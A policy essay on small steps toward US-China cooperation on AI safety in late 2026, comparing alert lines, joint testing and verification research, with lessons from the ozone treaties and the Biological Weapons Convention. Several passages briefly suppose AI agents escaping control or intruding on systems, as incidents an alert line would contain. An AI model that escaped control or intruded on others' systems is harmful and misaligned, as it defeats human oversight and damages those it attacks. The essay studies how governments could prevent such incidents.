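None of this prevents officials from answering an alert line. A president can agree to most small steps without a vote in Congress, while a treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress could help by requiring AI companies to make the reports that an alert line needs, but this doesn't look likely soon. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI and expects little legislation before a major incident.

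The accusation that Chinese companies already take what they can gives American opponents of engagement a strong argument. In September the FBI and two other agencies said that Chinese developers had made "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, a practice known as distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. If the agencies are right, American laboratories have good reason not to show Chinese testers their models or their best testing methods. The argument is much weaker against sending warnings or agreeing on definitions, which contain little to steal.

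Chinese sceptics argue that the United States uses safety to keep China behind. They can point to Bessent, who said that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI standards and "roll those out to the world". The Fudan analysis treats this as an ambition to set the rules for everyone. They can also doubt that an American promise would last. Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed the chip rule on domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. If American departments can act against the spirit of a summit three days before it, Chinese negotiators have some reason to offer only what they could do without.

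Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but told The Straits Times that it would not change America's choice to compete with China. "We need not harbour excessive illusions," he said. It is hard to know how widely officials share these doubts, because most of the public criticism comes from state media and academics quoted there. The Fudan analysis is more optimistic about the long run, but it also predicts slow progress, one technical issue at a time.

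### Companies that want to slow down

In September the heads of several leading American AI companies called for slower AI development, which their own government refuses to consider. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei argued that development should slow enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers, and more international cooperation, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a coordinated slowdown. Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026), in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, report that more than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement in favour of one, apparently the July letter "Pacing the Frontier".

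This makes it harder to argue that only outsiders want a slowdown. Some companies have also acted on the idea. In late September OpenAI delayed its latest model over its researchers' safety concerns, and Altman said that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". A delay like this costs money, so by Kydd's logic about costly signals it is more informative to others than an essay. But OpenAI could change its mind next month, and Chinese officials have no way to check what it is training.

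Trump's allies dismiss the warnings about AI as overblown or self-serving. The charge of self-interest is somewhat plausible, because leading AI companies would benefit from a slowdown that kept cheaper rivals from catching up. But they would also lose sales, and OpenAI delayed its own product.

Other companies have more to lose from a slowdown. Shares in Micron, Intel, AMD and SanDisk fell by up to 7% after the call for one, since chipmakers profit from fast growth. Senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not supported slowing down for safety, according to Mint. Companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba compete through open models, low prices and quick releases, and a slowdown now would leave them behind the American leaders.

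The larger problem with Amodei's essay, at least for diplomacy, is that it sought cooperation with China, which he said a worldwide slowdown would require, while urging the United States to keep restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". From an American point of view, these positions are consistent, because a country with a comfortable lead can slow down without being overtaken. To Beijing, the proposal looks like a request to accept second place. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said that excluding China from AI innovation would itself raise the risk of losing control. A proposal that left out chips would have been harder to dismiss, though it might also have had less support in Washington.

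Companies could slow down voluntarily, without a law. This would seem to fit the "tremendous self-regulation" that Trump says he wants, according to Mint's *Trump’s AI game plan*. But each company would risk losing customers to those that didn't slow down, which is a prisoner's dilemma. A formal agreement between competitors to hold back products could also violate competition law unless the government approved it.

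### Rival forums and the countries in between

Both powers are also gathering partners. In the summer of 2026, China launched an international organisation for AI cooperation in Shanghai with about thirty countries, Infobae reported. This appears to be the World AI Cooperation Organization China had proposed a year earlier. The United States prefers smaller groups of partners. Trump met the leaders of India, Australia and Japan in Manila on 17 November and wants closer cooperation with them on AI, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

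Separate groups of countries can be useful because countries that trust each other agree faster, but the groups risk settling on different standards. If two groups define an AI incident differently, for example, one will have to give up its definition in any later agreement between them. Governments could reduce this risk with little effort by publishing their drafts and letting outsiders comment.

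Countries outside the two powers have reason to worry about being left out. Liu expects American allies to hear about decisions afterwards instead of helping to make them. The chip rule, for example, is purely an American regulation, but it determines who may buy advanced chips in Singapore or Brazil.

The same rule may be useful to these countries. To show that they don't knowingly supply restricted customers, exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers' identity and ownership. A government could ask data centres on its territory for the same information and learn who is using large amounts of computing power there. This would be a modest start on the kind of chip register that the MIRI draft needs, and it wouldn't require an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

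Middle powers can also take other steps without the United States or China. They have already kept the International AI Safety Report going after the American withdrawal, and most of them test models together without China. They could set up alert lines among themselves. They could also require foreign developers to report intrusions by their AI agents as a condition of selling in their markets, though a large market such as the European Union could insist on this more easily than a small country. But none of them can limit training in American and Chinese data centres.

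The G20 includes the United States, China and many of the countries in between, so it would be a natural place to bring them together. Its leaders meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December, but the United States has narrowed the agenda and did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026). The programme includes new technologies, deregulation and energy security. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that American planners were treating the summit largely as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet.

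Even that meeting was not quite certain. Aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News about two weeks before the summit that Xi would come. The Romanian report *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) states that on 4 December he said only that China would be represented in some form, without saying by whom.

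## The steps compared: risk, benefit and what they lead to

The political conditions for a large agreement were missing in early December 2026, so rival governments could realistically choose only among smaller steps. The table compares six of them. The ratings are editorial judgements on a rough scale of minimal, low, moderate and high. They build on the four risks that Bucknall and colleagues identified, but that paper rated broad areas of research, so readers applying it to these steps could reasonably reach different ratings.

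| Step | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances the rival's capabilities | Exposes secrets | Opens the way to sabotage | What it can achieve | How easily a state can back out | Needs verification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | A shared account of the facts | Very easily | No |
| Information exchange | Low | Low | Moderate | Minimal | Better tests and safeguards in both countries | Easily, but it can't take back what it has told | No |
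| Statements of limits | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | A standard for judging later conduct | Easily, with some embarrassment | Only if others rely on the statement |
| Incident channel | Minimal | Minimal | Low | Low | Faster containment, fewer misread accidents | Easily, by not answering | Only proof of who sent a message |
| Joint testing (harmless tasks, open-weight model) | Minimal | Low | Low | Minimal | Test scores that mean the same in both countries | Easily | No, since each side can rerun the test |
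| Joint verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Low | Moderate | Tools for checking later limits | Easily, and published results remain | No, but both sides must examine the tools |

Joint testing rates well only because the conditions in brackets limit it to harmless tasks and open models. With weapons tasks or closed models, the risk to secrets would be high. Bucknall and colleagues also point out that a good test for a dangerous ability gives a developer who wants that ability a way to measure progress. A sceptic could add that harmless tasks are the least informative, so testers would soon want to move on to others, and that joint testing should be rated on where it is heading rather than where it starts.

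The "moderate" rating for sabotage in verification research is a little higher than Bucknall and colleagues' own. Although research alone gives a saboteur little to attack, the tools designed together are meant for later use, and a flaw that one side plants now could hide cheating for years. Someone with more faith in open designs and rewards for finding flaws would choose "low". The "minimal" rating for capabilities may be too low for formal verification, the branch of this work that tries to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification. Bucknall and colleagues think it could reveal properties of a model that its own developers didn't know about.

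People could also dispute the incident channel's "low" risk rating, since warnings reveal weaknesses, but the rating seems about right because the victim has often already noticed the intrusion.

### The safest steps usually change least

Scientific assessment and statements of limits carry minimal risk on every count, and it is hard to point to anything they have changed. These facts are related because a step mostly changes a government's behaviour by giving it new information, which might help a rival, or by stopping it from doing something it wanted to do, which might lose it an advantage. A summary of published papers involves little new information or restraint. The same is true of a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons when both presidents already wanted that.

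The incident channel is the clearest exception. A warning can tell the recipient something new and urgent, but the sender loses little by giving it, because both sides want the escaped agent stopped. A shared definition of an AI incident is also low-risk and useful, since it would let two countries compare their records without giving each other access to them.

Verification research has no immediate effect, but without it governments could hardly check a future limit on training. Bucknall and colleagues expect each side to put more trust in a tool it helped to design, which is a reason to do some of the research jointly. Joint work also makes it easier to fit the tool to both countries' equipment.

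A riskier step doesn't always bring more benefit. For example, exchanging exact test questions about biological weapons would expose more than exchanging the general method, and could spoil the test.

### The argument that small steps lead to larger ones

People who support a step that changes little often hope it will lead to one that changes more. Their argument is roughly that officials and scientists who meet regularly learn what the other side does and fears, and that trust grows as each side sees the other keep small promises. On this view, knowledge and trust make the next step easier to take. In terms of the trust threshold, better knowledge reduces the possible loss, and experience raises the estimated chance of good faith. Eventually a binding rule would require only slightly more than the states already do, and they would accept it.

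The argument also holds only if the governments want the next step once it is easier to take. A government that doesn't want a limit has no use for easier inspections to check it.

Each of these premises can fail separately. If there were four, and each had a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be only about 24% (0.7⁴). The 70% is invented, but it shows how an argument can be plausible at every step and still usually fail. Two older agreements, one on the ozone layer and one on biological weapons, give some idea of which premises are weak.

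### From Vienna to Montreal: the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1973 the chemists Frank Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina began to ask what happened to CFCs as they built up in the atmosphere, according to Environmental History's *This Day in History*. They concluded that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation.

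Governments started with research on the ozone layer. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* traces the sequence from 1977, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a plan for international research and monitoring. UNEP decided in 1981 to draft a convention, and governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. It covered research, cooperation and monitoring but did not require anyone to produce fewer CFCs. This disappointed many people, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set binding controls on certain CFCs and on halons, a related group of chemicals.

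The small step may not by itself explain the large one, because much else changed in those 30 months. In May 1985 British scientists reported in *Nature* that ozone levels over Antarctica fell sharply for part of each year. At a meeting later that year, Kuthunur writes, NASA scientist Pawan Bhartia showed a satellite image that revealed the size of the ozone hole for the first time. When governments signed the protocol, researchers had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole, but it was much harder to call the danger theoretical.

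Industry also changed its position. As late as 1986 a spokesman for DuPont, a leading CFC producer, said there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". DuPont may have objected mainly to the regulation being unilateral, because rules that also bound foreign competitors would hurt it less. Later that year the company publicly supported international limits. ADST, an American archive of diplomats' oral histories, credits the protocol's success partly to having industry representatives in the negotiations and to dividing the burden fairly between countries. Its account draws on the memories of an American negotiator, who might be expected to emphasise negotiation, but these conditions didn't come from the Vienna Convention either.

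This case supports some of the premises better than others. The international research programme did build knowledge, though the decisive discovery came from a British national survey. There is little sign that growing trust mattered, and much of the bargaining was between the United States and the European Community, which were allies with competing chemical industries. The convention's legal duties can't explain the protocol, because the protocol was agreed before the convention took effect in 1988, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

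The premise about cost has the strongest support. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* says that the Vienna meeting gave UNEP the power to start negotiating a protocol. When scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months later, governments already had a forum, a mandate and negotiators who knew the subject. Drafting the convention had taken about four years. If governments had started that work only after the discovery, they would probably have agreed on binding limits later, though nobody can say by how much.

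The protocol itself is stronger evidence that agreements can grow. Governments have revised it in London, Copenhagen, Montreal, Beijing and, in 2016, Kigali. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* reports that these revisions changed the deadlines for phasing out chemicals and added new chemicals to the list. But the protocol began with a binding limit, a much larger first step than any of the six in the table.

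### Nearly forty years of returns on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. Instead, its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, starting in 1987, to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) lists what governments now report: research laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, publication of research, relevant laws, past weapons programmes, and vaccine factories.

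These annual returns are a good test of the stepping-stone argument because they resemble what many people propose for AI. They are modest, regular and fairly cheap, and the two superpowers took part from early on.

By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 member states, or 57%, had sent in that year's return, and more may have followed. The record for a full year was 113 returns in 2024, about 60% of the membership at the time. Participation has risen for most of the past decade, but after nearly four decades of the exchange, roughly two in five members still don't take part in a typical year. Bhutan's delegates told a meeting in 2025 that small states mainly lacked staff and money rather than political will, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025).

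The returns have provided less information than their list of subjects suggests. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, found doubts about whether governments report completely and accurately, little analysis of the returns, and restricted access to many of them. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) adds that people broadly agree the returns contain too little detail to show whether a state is complying. Preparing the returns also has a domestic benefit, because ministries that rarely talk to each other have to work out together which laboratories their country has.

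The Soviet Union took part in the exchange while running an enormous secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Any government that took Soviet returns as evidence of good faith would have been badly wrong.

The returns also did little to make verification easier. In the 1990s members negotiated a binding protocol that would have included visits to laboratories and factories. The talks stopped in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would endanger security and business secrets and do little to catch cheats. Members had exchanged forms for fourteen years without learning from them how to inspect a laboratory without exposing its secrets. In 2025 delegates said that the returns could not even serve as the model for the declarations a verification system would need.

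Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it didn't. That December, the yearly meeting failed to agree on its programme or rules of procedure (BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025) and closed on the first of its three scheduled days.

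By August 2026 delegates had provisionally agreed on about 93.5% of the working group's report, but no part of it binds anyone unless they agree on all of it. On verification, the draft mainly proposes another working group, which a conference in 2027 would set up, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The current group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

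The convention's ban on biological weapons has still probably helped keep them from spreading as widely as many people feared. But the ban came before the returns, so it isn't evidence that the returns led to further cooperation.

### Whether small steps get in the way

Some BWC members think that voluntary measures distract governments from developing real verification, while others see them as a way to try out ideas for it. The order of events slightly favours the second view, since members were already submitting returns when they began to negotiate a protocol, and the negotiations failed because of objections to the protocol itself. The returns may still have made that failure easier to accept, because governments could point to something they were doing.

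There is little sign so far that talks on AI have displaced anything else. When the American and Chinese talks lapsed after Geneva in 2024, the two governments negotiated nothing stronger apart from the one sentence on nuclear weapons, though one episode can't settle the matter. The danger would be greater if a president answered demands for an incident-reporting law by pointing to the dialogue, because the alert line needs such a law to work.

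A government could also use cooperation as cover while it raced ahead. The Soviet returns show that this can happen, and a state that planned to cheat on AI would have good reason to attend meetings and sign statements. As with the Lima sentence, this does little harm unless the other side becomes less vigilant. Steps also differ in how much they depend on honesty. A power company can check a warning against its own logs, and both sides can take apart a jointly designed sensor, but nobody can do much to check a statement of intent.

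The objection about time is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues cite a yearly fall of two-thirds in the computing power needed for a given ability. At that rate, the power needed would fall to about a sixteenth over the 30 months between Vienna and Montreal (3^2.5 ≈ 15.6), so a limit that seemed strict when talks began could be loose by the time governments signed it. The wait can also be much longer than 30 months, as it has been for the biologists since 1987.

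The usual reply is that small steps waste time only if governments could have agreed on something stronger instead. In late 2026 that seems unlikely, because Trump has opposed a slowdown and China has rejected the version on offer. But this reply can become an excuse, since there is always some reason to think the moment isn't right. For a few months after a serious incident, both governments might be willing to accept real limits, and spending those months arranging a dialogue would be a bad mistake.

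It is better to start early on the steps that take longest. Engineers may need years to develop and test reliable devices for data centres, and they can begin before a treaty is likely. Negotiators can also draft definitions and inspection rules before anyone is ready to sign them. This work saves time later, whereas repeated meetings to exchange general views on risk probably don't.

### What the steps that led further had in common

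With so few cases, any list of common features is tentative. The most important seems to be that something outside the talks made governments want the next agreement. For ozone it was the hole over Antarctica, and for the 1988 nuclear experiment it was Gorbachev's rise and the improvement in US-Soviet relations that followed. But a shock isn't always enough. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, yet governments didn't revive the BWC protocol. Perhaps this was because inspecting foreign laboratories didn't seem like a way to prevent such letters, whereas limiting CFCs was a fairly direct response to the ozone hole. An AI incident might likewise lead to demands for better security at one company rather than an agreement with China.

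The successful steps also produced something the next agreement could use. Vienna provided a mandate to negotiate, and the nuclear experiment provided tested instruments and data for calibrating seismometers. The BWC returns, by contrast, mostly just led to more returns. By this measure, joint verification research looks the most promising of the six AI steps. An incident channel could also help later agreements if the two sides recorded and reviewed what went wrong, because they would learn which reporting duties were missing.

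It also helped that the next rule covered something measurable. Inspectors can measure an explosion, and governments can add up the tonnes of CFCs made by a limited number of factories. The BWC allows states to hold dangerous microbes in types and quantities that fit peaceful purposes, so an inspector often has to judge what a laboratory intends. AI falls somewhere between these cases, because training compute is a quantity, though a hard one to measure, but deciding whether a model is for medicine or cyberattacks requires a judgment about purpose.

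Finally, one reluctant state could not easily stop the ozone negotiations, because they could begin with the main producers and let other countries join later. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) decide by consensus, and CBW Events notes that without this rule the group drafting the protocol could have carried on after 2001, as a number of delegates wanted. At the yearly meeting in December 2025, about a dozen delegations spoke in a procedural dispute and none explicitly supported Russia's position, CBW Events reported, but the dispute still kept the meeting from achieving anything of substance. Either government can block the American and Chinese dialogue, but neither has to wait for the 187 other BWC members. The dialogue lacks a Vienna-style mandate, since neither government has published any instruction to its officials to draft something stronger.
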